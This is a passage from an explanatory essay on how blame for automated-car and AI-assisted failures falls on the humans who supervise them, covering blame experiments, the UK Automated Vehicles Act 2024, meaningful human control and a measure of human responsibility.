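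The objection works well for the news and the podcast. It is weaker for the daydream, since nobody decides to let their mind wander. The vigilance studies that Bainbridge cited found that even highly motivated people lose concentration. Drivers can choose not to use the automation, but this makes them blameworthy only if they know what hours of supervising do to attention. Beckers and colleagues suspect that most people don't. They did not tell their participants about the research, so the experiment can't show whether people who knew about it would judge Robyn differently.

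The objection does not apply to the attentive Robyn, who did what the role required. But participants did not know how many seconds Robyn had, and may have assumed that someone who was watching could have responded. The article's title says that drivers "cannot reasonably avoid" these crashes, a stronger claim than participants read.

### When the human and the machine both make a mistake

*Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2020) used stories about a car with a main driver and a backup driver, who was meant to monitor the main driver and correct errors. Either driver could be a person or a machine. In one set of stories, the main driver headed for a pedestrian, the backup driver did nothing, and the pedestrian died. When the main driver was a machine and the backup was a person, the story resembled the Uber crash in Tempe.

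Participants blamed the human more than the machine in all five studies, but the size of the difference varied a great deal.

| Study | People who judged these crashes | Form of the story | Extra blame on the human, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 786 | Short description | 16.9 |
| 2 | 382 | Short description | 17.5 |
| 3 | 389 | Choice between hitting one person and hitting five | 3.6 |
| 4 | 375 | Realistic newspaper article | 10.7 |
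| 5 | 2,000 | Realistic newspaper article | 2.6 |

Where participants rated both blame and causal responsibility, the figures combine the two. The first study includes cars with two human drivers or two machine drivers. The ratings for the machine cover both the car and the company that made it.

The machine received less blame when it shared the car with a person. In the first study, a machine acting as main driver got 57 points of blame when its backup was human and 68 when the backup was a machine, although it had done the same thing in both cases. In the second study, a machine that drove alone got about 76 points and one with a human backup about 60. Having the last chance to prevent the crash made only a small difference, and its direction varied across the studies. This is surprising, because in the accidents described earlier the person who got the blame usually had the last chance.

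Awad and colleagues concluded that juries would be too lenient with manufacturers in crashes of this kind, so governments should regulate the cars directly. The last of their five studies gives this conclusion only modest support. It is the best of the five for predicting what juries will do, because it used realistic articles and a representative sample of Americans, and its participants gave the human less than three extra points of blame.

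The gap between the driver and the manufacturer was about 20 times as large in the Robocar experiment. One likely reason is that Robocar detected its limit and signaled the driver to take over, so participants may have thought it had worked as intended. The car in the newspaper articles drove into someone without signaling. Elish's conjecture that moral crumple zones form when the machine performs as designed would predict this difference, but no experiment has compared the two kinds of crash directly.

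### Crashes with one party at fault

Other researchers have found that people blame the machine more. The Society for Risk Analysis' *People Blame a Vehicle's Automated System More Than Its Driver* describes a study of cars with driver assistance, such as a Tesla on Autopilot, led by Peng Liu of Tianjin University. When the automation caused a crash, people blamed it and its manufacturer more than they blamed the driver when the driver caused one.

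This seems to contradict Awad and colleagues, but the two studies made different comparisons. Liu's participants judged crashes caused by either the automation or the driver, while Awad's judged a person and a machine that had both failed in the same crash. People can blame a machine more than a person when only one of them made a mistake, and less when both did. The drop from 76 to 60 points in Awad's second study fits this explanation.

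*When both human and machine drivers make mistakes* (Zhai, Gao and colleagues, 2023), a later paper that Liu co-authored, fits this pattern too. It examined crashes caused jointly by a distracted test driver and a faulty automated system, first through public comments on the Uber case and then through a vignette experiment. In both, people held the test driver more responsible than the manufacturer but still held the manufacturer partly responsible. The commenters and participants gave conflicting reasons for their judgments, so an average rating can hide disagreement.

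Professional judges also treat a driverless vehicle more harshly than a human driver. *Judging Autonomous Vehicles* reports experiments with 967 trial judges. In one, sunlight reflecting off a building caused a taxi to hit a pedestrian who was texting while jaywalking. Half the judges read that the reflection had fooled an autonomous taxi's sensors, and the other half read that it had distracted a human driver. According to the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, judges assigned 52 percent of the fault to the autonomous taxi and 43 percent to the human-driven one. Nobody in the autonomous taxi could have taken over, so the judges had no operator to blame.

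People do not always judge machines more harshly. In some of Awad's stories, the main driver was on a safe course until the backup driver wrongly swerved into the pedestrian. Participants blamed the backup driver about 60 points more than the main driver, and it made no reliable difference whether the backup driver was human. *Who's to Blame?* (Meier, Wylie and Laham, 2025) reports the same result from three studies with 628 participants, using stories about driving, medicine and the military in which the person and the machine acted independently. Participants put more blame on whichever party broke a norm, and the more they blamed one party, the less they blamed the other. The Robocar participants did not trade off blame in this way, perhaps because Robyn supervised the car and did not act independently.

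Zhang, Wallbridge and colleagues, psychologists at Cardiff University, found that people blamed an autonomous vehicle more than a human driver for the same crash in five of six scenarios, and much less in the sixth. In a follow-up experiment, they traced the reversal to how foreseeable the incident was. Whether people blame a machine more than a person therefore depends on the accident, so a single scenario can't establish a general rule.

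### The effect of being able to take over

People may attract blame for a machine's mistake just by having a way to intervene. In *The existence of manual mode increases human blame for AI mistakes*, Arnestad, Meyers and colleagues surveyed 454 Americans about a fully autonomous car that injured a child by mistake. Respondents blamed the human more in versions where the car had an override. According to the American Council on Science and Health, they saw the human as more of a cause and thought more about what the human could have done differently.

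An override can make a person more responsible if it gives them a real chance to prevent harm. But it is useless to someone who has no reason to use it until the car has already hit a child. Adding a manual mode may therefore do more to protect the manufacturer from blame than to prevent injuries.

*Not in Control, but Liable?* found that people still assign some responsibility to occupants who have no control over a fully automated car, because they think the occupants should have foreseen what might happen.

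Avery (2022) studied handovers directly in *Fumble! Anti-Human Bias in the Wake of Socio-Technical System Failures*, the closest work to Beckers and colleagues' experiment. He asked people eligible for jury service to judge a crash in a partly autonomous car and a racially biased bail decision made with an algorithm's help. When a machine had handed control to a person, participants put most of the fault on that person, even when that person was too disadvantaged to meet any reasonable standard of care. When one person had handed control to another, participants divided the fault equally between them.

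Avery calls this "fumble bias". It appeared whether he asked about blame, cause or legal liability, which makes it less likely that the Robocar ratings depended on the vagueness of the word "responsible". Participants faulted a party more when it seemed to them more capable of moral action. Avery also found that teaching people about handovers might partly correct the bias. This is the best available evidence on the question that Beckers and colleagues left open, though Avery wants more research on it.

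Avery's comparison with human handovers is useful because it holds the handover constant, but it does not prove that dividing blame equally is fair. A machine cannot deserve blame, whereas a human who hands over badly can deserve half of it, so some shift toward the people involved is reasonable. The problem is that participants shifted the blame to the person who received control rather than to the people who had designed the handover.

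### Nurses, bankers and mushroom pickers

*In the loop, out of sync* (2026), a study of medical AI, did find that people blame designers for bad design. In its scenario, an AI system wrongly classified a hospital patient as low priority, and the patient died. Participants rated the system, the IT staff who designed it, a nurse and the hospital's board. In the first experiment, with 260 people, the nurse's rating was much the same whether she had to approve each decision or could only step in when necessary. It differed sharply only when the system ran without her.

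The second experiment had 520 participants and also varied whether the system met the conditions for meaningful human control, which are that the system responds to the reasons people consider important and that someone understands its abilities and limits. When the system failed these conditions, participants blamed the IT staff and the board more but blamed the nurse no less. The effects were fairly small, accounting for about 2 percent of the variation in ratings for the IT staff and 3 percent for the board. Participants still blamed the nurse, as they had Robyn, but they blamed the designers more than they had Robocar's manufacturer, probably because this story pointed to a fault in the system, whereas the Robocar story described only faults in the driver.

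The pattern extends to office work. In *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026) ran four studies with about 1,800 participants. Each study described a bank's lending team that had made a harmful mistake, such as discriminating against applicants, without indicating which member had caused it. Participants gave the person 7 to 14 more points of responsibility, out of 100, when their teammate was an AI system than when it was a human.

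Participants in Nyilasy and colleagues' study blamed the person even when they imagined being that person, although people usually avoid blaming themselves. The researchers attribute this to autonomy. Participants saw the AI system as following instructions within limits that others had set, and so treated the person as the one who could have decided otherwise. The bankers whom Lee and colleagues interviewed had a similar problem because they had to explain loan refusals they had not decided on. Nyilasy and colleagues did not register their predictions in advance and studied only one line of work, so an independent replication would be valuable.

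Closeness to the harm does not seem to explain these results. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) describes chains of events in which one party starts an action and another carries it out. When a person and an AI system both intended the harm, participants saw the person as the greater cause, even if the AI was nearer the end of the chain. Together with the small effect of having the last chance to act in Awad's studies, this suggests that people look for a human who could have chosen differently, whether or not that human was closest to the harm.

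Ability can still matter to people's judgments. In a study by Leichtmann, Hinterreiter and colleagues (2024), participants sorted pictures of mushrooms into edible and poisonous with help from an AI app, then read about a person who was poisoned after the app made a mistake. How much they blamed each party depended on whether they thought that party had a duty to prevent the poisoning and was capable of doing so. How much they blamed themselves depended on how well they could recognize a wrong classification. This conflicts with the Robocar result, possibly because these participants had just tried the task, while most of the people who judged Robyn had little or no experience of supervising a car.

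### From ratings to verdicts

People who rate invented crashes online don't have to live with the result, discuss it with other jurors or listen to days of evidence. Real juries have reached different verdicts in Autopilot cases. The jury in *Benavides* assigned Tesla a third of the fault, while according to CarExpert an earlier jury in California cleared the company, with jurors blaming the driver's distraction. The wording of the question may also affect whom people blame. *Understanding Attitudes toward Autonomous Vehicle in Tort Liability* (2025) compares legal with everyday language in a South Korean experiment with 6,200 participants, but it concerns fully autonomous cars, so it doesn't test blame after a takeover.

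Studies with mock jurors, who read a lawsuit and decide whether the defendant is liable, come somewhat closer to a trial. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes one with more than 1,300 participants, in which a patient sued a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or a lung cancer. AZmed, which sells AI software for radiology, reports that 72.9 percent of mock jurors held the radiologist liable when an AI system had found the bleed, compared with 50 percent when the system had missed it too. For the cancer, the figures were 78.7 and 63.5 percent.

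A radiologist who dismisses a software warning is much like a driver who ignores a takeover request, except that the radiologist has plenty of time. The mock jurors were more willing than the Robocar participants to consider the difficulties the person faced. When they learned that half of the AI system's alarms were false, the share who held the radiologist liable for the missed bleed fell from 72.9 to 48.8 percent.

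The number of times the radiologist reviewed the scan also affected people's judgments. In *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, a follow-up with 282 participants, nearly 75 percent thought the radiologist had failed in the duty of care if they had reviewed the scan once, compared with 53 percent if they had reviewed it twice. The mistake and the harm to the patient were the same in both cases.

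## The British Automated Vehicles Act and other rules on who answers

The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* settles in advance who will answer for a self-driving car's crash in Great Britain. While the car is driving itself, the person behind the wheel is generally immune from prosecution for how it drives, and a company answers to the regulator instead. This keeps the criminal law from turning the person into a moral crumple zone, at least until the car asks them to take over.

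### The user-in-charge

The immunity covers a "user-in-charge", a person who, while an authorized self-driving feature is on, is in the car and in a position to control it but is not controlling it. The government may authorize a car only if it can travel safely and legally without anyone watching the car or the road in case they need to step in.

The immunity covers every offense arising from how the car drives, from speeding to causing death by dangerous driving. The user-in-charge must still be awake, fit to drive and in the driver's seat, according to the Department for Transport's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 Explanatory Notes* (2024). She also remains responsible for matters such as insurance, tolls and children's seat belts. She commits a new offense if she uses a car in an obviously dangerous state, and she loses the immunity if she tampers with the car so that it drives itself where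 it shouldn't.

The Act gives no immunity to people who use driver assistance, however good the system is. Under this law George McGee and Kevin Aziz Riad would have counted as ordinary drivers, and so would Rafaela Vasquez, because her test car needed someone to watch the road. For such cars the Act relies on marketing rules, which make it an offense for a company to promote driver assistance in a way that could confuse drivers into thinking they need not pay attention.

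### The company that answers instead

Every authorized car must have an "authorised self-driving entity", usually the manufacturer or software developer that applied for the car's authorization. This company has general responsibility for keeping the car safe and legal. If the car does something that would be an offense for a human driver, the transport secretary can fine the company, order it to fix the problem or make it compensate other road users. The transport secretary can also suspend or withdraw the car's authorization.

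The company does not commit a driving offense, though. The Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission, which proposed the law, wanted the regulator to find out what had gone wrong and prevent a repeat. In their example, a company would not automatically get the £130 fine that a human driver gets for stopping in a box junction, a marked area that traffic must keep clear.

Criminal law applies to the company mainly if it misleads the regulator. Giving false safety information or withholding required information is a crime. The offense is more serious if the information would have revealed a higher risk of the kind of incident that then killed or seriously injured someone. Regulations may require the company to nominate an individual who is responsible for the information. That person commits the same offense as the company unless they prove they took all reasonable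 precautions. Senior managers are also guilty if they consented to or connived at the offense.

The Act requires the nominated individual's consent, and the job is to make sure that the information is accurate, so the role is less like a crumple zone than it might appear. Mark Forkner, the Boeing pilot, had no such notice that he might be held personally responsible for what the company told the FAA.

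Under an earlier law, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, the car's insurer compensates injured people directly, so they do not have to wait for anyone to settle who was at fault.

### Why the Law Commissions drew the line there

The Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission's *Automated Vehicles* (2022) came out of a review that began in 2018 and included three public consultations. It started from research showing that people find it harder to monitor a task passively than to do it. "The law should not make unrealistic demands of humans," the commissioners wrote. They concluded that once people are told they can stop paying attention, the law cannot hold them accountable for failing to notice a problem.

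The commissioners thought it fair to expect a person to respond to a takeover request, which the Act calls a "transition demand". They distinguished being receptive to a signal from monitoring, since a person can hear a telephone ring without watching it.

The Law Commissions rejected proposals that would have required more of users. Engineers' guidelines expected the person in some automated cars to react to a tire blowout, and French law required users to make way for emergency vehicles. The Commissions pointed out that even fully engaged drivers often fail to deal with a blowout, and that someone listening to loud music may not hear a siren. They worried that lawmakers would base users' duties on what the machine could not do, regardless of whether a distracted person could do it. They warned that such duties "could be used to blame human users for failures within the ADS" (the automated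 driving system), which is very close to Elish's definition of a moral crumple zone.

The commissioners were much less certain about how long a person needs to take over. Some of the people they consulted doubted that anyone could safely take control of a moving car without far more than ten seconds' notice. Like Zhang and colleagues, the commissioners declined to name a single figure, leaving each company to justify its own and the regulator to check it.

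They also considered what should happen just after a handover. In their example, a car turns the wrong way into a one-way street, and the person who takes over is immediately committing an offense. They first proposed a defense only if a competent and careful driver "could not have avoided the offence". Several respondents thought this too strict, because a person who looks up from something else and sees an imminent collision may do their best and still drive worse than someone who had been paying attention. The commissioners agreed, and recommended protecting anyone whose driving met the standard reasonably expected "in the circumstances".

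The Act follows the more generous version. In its notes on the Act, however, the Department for Transport describes the immunity as covering situations where careful and competent driving "could not have avoided" an offense, almost exactly the test the commissioners had abandoned. The notes are not part of the Act, but courts sometimes use such notes to interpret a law.

### One crash at three moments

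Suppose Anna is reading a book while her authorized car drives along a motorway at 70 mph. A van has broken down in her lane, and her car gives her ten seconds to take over.

Suppose that, before any request for Anna to take over, the car fails to detect the van and hits it, killing the van's driver. Anna is the user-in-charge, so she has committed no driving offense, even if she would have seen the van in plenty of time had she looked up. The regulator investigates the company, and the insurer compensates the family. If Anna had been using driver assistance, she would have been the driver and could have faced a charge of causing death by dangerous or careless driving.

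**During the transition.** The car detects the van and asks Anna to take over. If it hits the van four seconds later, before she has touched the wheel, she is still immune. Under section 7 of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, the government must set requirements designed to keep the car driving safely and legally throughout the transition.

Now suppose Anna grabs the wheel after four seconds, swerves and hits a car in the next lane. She has become the driver, but she keeps her immunity if the crash resulted from something her car did while it was driving, such as approaching the van too fast, and her own driving met the standard reasonably expected of a careful and competent driver in the circumstances. She probably did not check her blind spot, since few of the drivers in Gold and colleagues' simulator did. A court might excuse this because she had been reading four seconds earlier, but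 it might not if it compared her with a driver who had been watching the road all along.

**After the transition.** Anna ignores the request because she wants to finish her chapter. After ten seconds the car alerts her again, then stops in its lane with its hazard lights flashing, the minimum the Law Commissions expected of it. A truck runs into it, and the truck's driver dies. Anna's immunity ended after the ten seconds, so prosecutors can treat her as a driver who sat reading while her car stopped on a motorway. The Commissions said that someone in her position would be guilty of stopping unnecessarily in an active lane, and might also be guilty of careless or even dangerous driving. Failing to take over is not an offense in itself, so Anna would have committed no offense if the car had parked itself safely and legally.

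Few people would say Anna was unfairly blamed in this case. But suppose she put the book down at once and needed 12 seconds to understand what was happening. The slowest of Eriksson and Stanton's unhurried drivers took longer than that. Her immunity would still have ended, and her defence would depend on the court accepting that a careful person could have been that slow.

The Act has an exception for a car that does not deal safely with a missed request. If Anna's car had breached its requirements by braking violently instead of slowing gradually, she would be immune from any offense that resulted. She would need only enough evidence to raise the issue, and the prosecution would then have to disprove it beyond reasonable doubt. On other points, the burden is on her to prove that she was the user-in-charge, and that either the ten seconds had not run out or the car had not made a valid request.

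The wording also seems to leave a gap. Read literally, it ends all immunity with the transition period, including the protection for people who take over and inherit the car's mistake. If Anna took over after nine seconds and found herself going the wrong way down a one-way street two seconds later, she could be guilty of an offense that does not depend on careless driving. She would have been protected if she had taken over sooner and been caught in the same position within the ten seconds. Parliament probably did not intend this, and a court may find a way around it.

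### Waiting for the first authorized car

No car has yet been authorized under the Act. The section that defines the user-in-charge was not in force when the Act became law in May 2024, and the government cannot authorize any car until both Houses of Parliament have approved a statement of safety principles. The statement was still a draft in September 2026, when the transport technology association ITS UK supported it in its *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026). The government aims to implement the Act fully in 2027, according to Carrilho, a writer for the website Net Zero Compare.

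Companies are planning driverless passenger services in London, and the London Assembly's *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) has a section on who decides whether to allow them. A car authorized to travel without a user-in-charge must have a licensed operator, a company that deals with problems during the journey. The car's passengers have no driving duties.

### Germany, Mercedes and the "computer driver"

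Germany changed its road traffic law in 2017 to let drivers turn their attention away while an automated system drives. The person is still legally the driver, and must take over when the system prompts them or when "obvious circumstances" show that it can no longer handle the driving. Lawmakers gave bad weather and important road signs as possible examples. The Law Commissions objected that someone who is not concentrating is unlikely to notice a road sign, or that the car has failed to follow it. Victims are well protected in Germany because the car's keeper, usually its owner, must compensate them without proof of fault. But drivers are in a weaker position than in Britain, because a court can decide afterwards that the circumstances were obvious.

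Mercedes-Benz started selling Drive Pilot in Germany under these rules in 2022. The system drove by itself in slow motorway traffic, and Mercedes said it would accept responsibility for crashes the system caused while it was on. The promise applied only to this product and did not remove the driver's duty to take over. In early 2026 Mercedes left Drive Pilot out of its updated S-Class, reportedly because of weak demand and high costs, and concentrated on driver assistance that people must supervise.

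That decision points to a problem for Britain too. A carmaker can avoid most of the responsibility by selling a system that is nearly as capable but requires the driver to watch the road. The Law Commissions anticipated this and wrote that the law must make it commercially worthwhile to build cars that are safe without human monitoring. The immunity is part of the answer, since customers may pay more for a car that lets them read while it drives. Drive Pilot's sales suggest they may not pay enough, although the system worked only in limited conditions.

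In their 2023 article *The Awkward Middle for Automated Vehicles*, William Widen, a law professor at the University of Miami, and Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, propose a rule that would also cover supervised systems. They would treat the software as a "computer driver" that owes other road users the same care as a human driver, and the manufacturer would pay if it drove negligently. Where a person and a computer share the driving, the person would become liable only after a fair opportunity to take over. Victims could then argue that the car drove badly, instead of having to prove a design defect, as the plaintiffs in *Benavides* tried to do. Because the proposal concerns compensation and the immunity in the British Act concerns crime, a country could adopt both.

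### Does immunity make people careless?

A person who cannot be prosecuted may take less care. The Act limits this risk by requiring the person to stay fit to drive and by ending their immunity if they ignore a takeover request. Experience with driver assistance also suggests that the threat of prosecution does little to keep people attentive. Tesla's customers were fully responsible for their cars, and many still failed to notice parked fire trucks.

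The immunity may discourage someone who happens to see danger from taking the wheel. Anna is fully immune if she does nothing before the car asks her to take over, but if she grabs the wheel, she becomes a driver and a court may examine how well she drove. The Association of Personal Injury Lawyers told the commissioners that it was crucial not to discourage people from correcting the car's mistakes. The more generous defense after a handover reduces this problem but does not eliminate it. Still, people who see a van in front of them will probably not stop to think about the law.

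Some people may also object that nobody goes to prison when an automated car kills someone through bad driving. The Law Commissions reported that the public strongly wants to punish human drivers who kill someone this way. Under the Act, a company that has been honest with the regulator faces fines and the loss of its authorization, but no driving charge. Convicting nobody is better than convicting someone who had no control, though it will be hard to explain to a victim's family.

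### Responsibility after the transition

The more serious objection is that the transition period may bring back the problem the Act is meant to solve. Like the autopilot rules that Elish criticized, the Act gives the person a set time to take over and then treats them as responsible, but it adds a possible criminal penalty. The law firm Freshfields (2022) predicted that it would be difficult to decide who is responsible when the system meets a situation it cannot handle and has to return control. *The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, by barristers at 39 Essex Chambers, calls this interplay between automation and human control one of the most concerning aspects of automated cars for road safety.

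The Act is much better than the arrangements Elish described. The car must drive safely while the person gets ready, the transition period must be long enough for them to prepare, and the car must cope if nobody takes over. But the government only has to ensure this "so far as" it considers "reasonably practicable". Officials can also misjudge how people will respond, as when official guidance supported Boeing's assumptions about its pilots. The Act will work better if regulators test the transition period on tired, distracted and slow people, and require companies to provide the data the commissioners wanted on how often users fail to take over.

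Stopping in a motorway lane is the hardest case. The company designs the stop and the regulator approves it, but a person who misses the request to take over may be held responsible for it in court. The commissioners accepted such stops for early systems because they thought a ban would hold the car to a higher standard than a human driver and could delay the technology. They expected the consequences to become less serious as cars got better at parking themselves.

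The rule could be harsh on people who fall ill. Someone who has a heart attack during the ten seconds has to rely on the general criminal law. The Law Commissions found that in England and Wales this law usually gives the right result, but by a complicated route that can require a plea of insanity. In Scotland, binding case law limits the relevant defense to causes outside the body, which excludes a heart attack, although prosecutors don't seem to apply that rule strictly. The Commissions recommended a specific defense for Scotland, but the part of the Act on criminal liability does not contain one.

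Anna's burden of proof matters too, because the evidence of when her car asked her to take over is in its computer. The commissioners recommended that cars record when the system switches on and off, and that companies share the data needed to settle insurance claims fairly. Given the dispute over Tesla's data in *Benavides*, a person facing a criminal charge would want at least the same access to the data.

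The Act also creates safety inspectors, who investigate crashes without assigning blame. The Department for Transport says an inspector could neutrally write that the driver "did not apply the brakes until five meters before the collision occurred", leaving any inference of blame to the reader. The BEA's account of the copilot's stick movements was similarly factual, and many readers inferred blame from it.

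## Whether variable autonomy shifts responsibility onto people

The British Act changes what the law expects of a person when a car hands back control. The computer scientists Methnani, Aler Tubella and colleagues (2021) would rather start with the design of the handover. In *Let Me Take Over*, they argue that variable autonomy, which lets the machine's share of the work change while the system is running, would secure meaningful human control. But control also moved between machine and person in the accidents that produced moral crumple zones, so variable autonomy arguably makes the problem worse.

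### What the proposal requires

Methnani and colleagues, at Umeå University in Sweden, object that many guidelines calling for "human oversight" treat the presence of a person as enough. A person who must approve every step slows the machine down and may know too little to judge. A supervisor who steps in only when needed may trust the machine too much or too little. If nobody is involved, nobody can correct a fault. Each arrangement suits some situations, so Methnani and colleagues want the arrangement to change as the situation does.

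The designers must decide in advance which parts of the machine's autonomy can change, such as what it may do without asking or what information it can reach, and who may change them. *A mini-review on mobile manipulators with Variable Autonomy*, about robots that move around and handle objects, distinguishes designs in which only the person, only the machine, or both can make the change. While the system is running, everyone involved must be able to tell who is transferring control of what, to whom, when and why. Methnani and colleagues extend this to designers, developers and policymakers, so that an investigator can trace a failure to the people responsible.

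One example is the Apple Card, a credit card whose lending system came from Goldman Sachs. New York's financial regulator investigated after customers complained that men were getting much higher credit limits than their wives, some of whom had better credit scores. Customers who objected were told that the algorithm had decided, and they had to wait six months to appeal. The regulator found no unlawful discrimination but criticized the lack of transparency and the poor response to customers. Apple's staff could not explain the decisions because they could not see how the system worked. Under variable autonomy, a particular employee would have the information to explain a decision and the power to take it over.

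This would probably have helped, but it is an easy test of the idea, because an employee can take time to read a customer's file without risking an accident. Methnani and colleagues admit that in high-risk situations, assuming a person can take over immediately "can result in severe miscoordination and ultimate system failure". They say that whoever receives control must be capable, available and authorized, and that designers must plan for that person not responding. They report no experiments and leave the question of how to keep people aware of what is happening to further research.

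The condition that the person be capable and available is the most important part of the proposal and the easiest to leave out. Tesla's Autosteer notice already makes roles explicit by stating that drivers are responsible for the car at all times. A company that only made roles explicit would make the driver easier to blame without making a successful takeover any more likely.

### Tracking and tracing

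The term "meaningful human control" comes from the debate over autonomous weapons, where many governments and campaigners supported the principle without agreeing on what it meant. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) proposed two necessary conditions for such control in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, and Methnani and colleagues adopt both.

The tracking condition requires a system to respond to the human reasons that matter in the circumstances, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of software trained to tell wolves from huskies in photographs. It relied on snow in the background, so it would have labeled a husky in the snow a wolf. Uber's software in Tempe had a similar fault. The reason to brake for a pedestrian is the same wherever she crosses, but the software did not account for people crossing outside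 a crosswalk. The relevant reasons need not be the operator's. A self-driving car that keeps to the speed limit when its passenger is in a hurry is tracking the lawmakers' reasons.

The tracing condition requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand both what it can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects. If programmers know a weapon's limits but assume that commanders will answer for its use, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon, nobody meets the condition.

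Mecacci and Santoni de Sio (2019), in *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness*, describe a split between knowledge and responsibility in cars that either a person or software can drive. The manufacturer may know the limits of both the software and the driver, but shift responsibility to the driver through terms and conditions. The driver accepts responsibility but overestimates the car or her own ability to take back control.

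Mecacci and Santoni de Sio apply the tracking condition to a 2016 crash in which a Tesla on Autopilot drove into a truck crossing the road, killing the Tesla's driver. They rank a driver's reasons by how directly they bear on the car's behavior, from immediate intentions, such as braking, to general ones, such as getting home safely. The car responded to the driver's immediate intentions, because it would have stopped if he had braked in time. But it did not respond to his general intention to arrive alive, because it did not detect the truck, and it did not recognize that he was ignoring its warnings and so did not slow down and stop in the emergency lane. They call this a control gap, in which the driver had stopped acting on his general intention and the car could not always carry it out for him.

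This requires more of a car than Tesla's usual defense, that the driver could have braked. It does not show that the driver was blameless, although the two authors doubt he was fully responsible, since he may not have understood the car's limits or his own. The tracing condition does not protect drivers either, because one well-informed engineer at the manufacturer could satisfy it while the police and the press still blame the driver.

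### The structural argument

The suspicion that variable autonomy itself shifts responsibility onto people rests on three premises:

1. Machines hand over the cases they cannot handle.
2. Supervising a machine leaves people less able to handle those cases.
3. Responsibility follows formal control at the moment of harm.

If all three are true, failures caused by the design will look like failures by the people who took over, even if nobody intends this.

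As an invented example, suppose a carmaker records 1,000 handovers to drivers who have been supervising for a long time, and 100 of them end in a crash. Drivers who had been driving all along would have crashed in 10. The carmaker logs all 100 crashes as human error because a person had control in each one, but 90 of them happened because the design gave control to people who were not ready for it.

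The car may still be safer than an ordinary one. Suppose the 1,000 handovers came from 100,000 hazards, and that people driving without the software would have crashed in 200 of those hazards, including the 10. If the software handles the other 99,000 without a crash, the total falls from 200 crashes to 100. The carmaker could truthfully say that its car halves crashes and that human error caused all the remaining ones. The first claim would be a good reason to buy the car, but the second would leave out the design's contribution to those crashes.

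We can't tell from the numbers whether any particular driver deserves blame. A prosecutor could say that a driver who had been paying attention would probably have avoided the crash, which is true of 90 of the 100 drivers. Those 90 could reply that the design had made them worse at taking over. The prosecutor could then point out that nine out of ten people who took over unprepared succeeded. That counts against a driver who was watching a film when she was supposed to be watching the road, but not against one whose handover came at an unusually bad moment, and a log that records only who had control wouldn't show the difference.

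### Measuring a person's contribution

Two engineers at Tel Aviv University have tried to put a number on how much a person adds to the decisions of an automated system. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, noted that designers often keep people in a system to deal with unexpected events that they may be unable to deal with, which can turn them into moral crumple zones. Their measure uses entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty in information theory. For a system that gives a signal *Y* to a person who then chooses an action *X*, it is

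Responsibility = *H*(*X* | *Y*) / *H*(*X*)

Here *H*(*X*) is the uncertainty about what the person will do, and *H*(*X* | *Y*) is the uncertainty that remains once we know the signal. If the signal lets us predict the person's action perfectly, no uncertainty remains and the score is 0. If the signal doesn't help us predict the action at all, the score is 1.

For example, suppose that software flags half of the items on a production line as defective, and that an inspector agrees with it 90% of the time, whether or not it flags the item. The score is 0.47. If the inspector agrees 99% of the time, the score falls to 0.08.

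*Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker* (Douer, Redlich and Meyer, 2019) applies the formula to a cheese factory in Israel. The factory has 30 milk containers, each with a sensor that signals the control room when the container is empty. The operator then presses a button to flush it with detergent. About once a month, a sensor short-circuits and signals that a full container is empty. But each container empties 4.8 times a day, so only about one alert in 4,000 is false.

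An operator can also try to remember when somebody last filled the container, and the operators thought they would be right about 90 percent of the time. Suppose an alert comes in and the operator believes that the container is still full. The alert is so reliable that there is still a 99.8 percent chance that the container is empty. The operator now has two choices:

- **Flush the container.** If it is full, this wastes 5,040 shekels' worth of milk and detergent. The chance of that is 0.22 percent, so the expected loss is about 11 shekels.
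- **Go and check.** If the container is empty, the trip delays production by 15 minutes, which costs 750 shekels. The expected loss is about 748 shekels.

The operator should therefore always flush, even when he has doubts. Once we know the signal, we know what he will do, so *H*(*X* | *Y*) and his score are both zero.

Douer and colleagues then told five people who worked at the factory a fictional story in which an operator followed a false alert on a busy morning and ruined 2,000 liters of milk. The control room operator among the five thought the operator in the story had acted mostly correctly and had little responsibility for the loss. The shift supervisor, the chief financial officer, the quality manager and a production worker all held him largely or fully responsible. In another version, he doubted a true alert and went to check, which delayed production. Three of the four who had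 blamed him for the ruined milk also held him responsible for the delay, even though most of the five thought he was right to check.

The supervisor complained that the operator should have called him, since in the story he had filled the container himself half an hour earlier. But false alerts cost the factory only about 1.3 shekels per alert, averaged over all alerts, so calling about every one would be worthwhile only if a call cost less than that. The factory might do better to have the control system flag an "empty" signal as a possible error when someone has just filled the container. The survey is anecdotal, as Douer and colleagues say, because it covered one person in each job, but it is an example of people blaming an operator for doing what the system was designed to make him do.

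The score measures only how much a person's decisions add to the machine's on average, so the operator can score zero even though he pressed the button that ruined the milk.

It also doesn't show whether the person's influence is any good. Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, had 60 students sort items by length as intact or defective, with help from software. They compared the students' scores with those of an ideal user, who would give the software's advice the weight it deserved.

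| Student's accuracy | Software's accuracy | Ideal score | Students' average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | 69% | 77% |
| Low | High | 12% | 46% |
| High | Low | 87% | 85% |
| High | High | 47% | 60% |

The inaccurate students overruled the accurate software far too often. Together they were worse at telling the items apart than the software would have been alone, yet the students' scores on the measure rose because they interfered more. Someone who ignored the software and tossed a coin would score 100 percent. The measure can therefore show a designer whether a person in the system has any real influence, but a high score doesn't prove good control, and no score settles who is to blame.

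Douer and Meyer's model is also hard to apply to a handover. It assumes that the system behaves the same way over time and that its user is rational and knows how accurate it is, and it leaves out timing. In a takeover, the odds change within seconds. Saad and Meyer have since modeled decisions in which conditions change over time, in *Quantifying Levels of Influence and Causal Responsibility in Dynamic Decision Making Events*.

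### Matching responsibility to ability and authority

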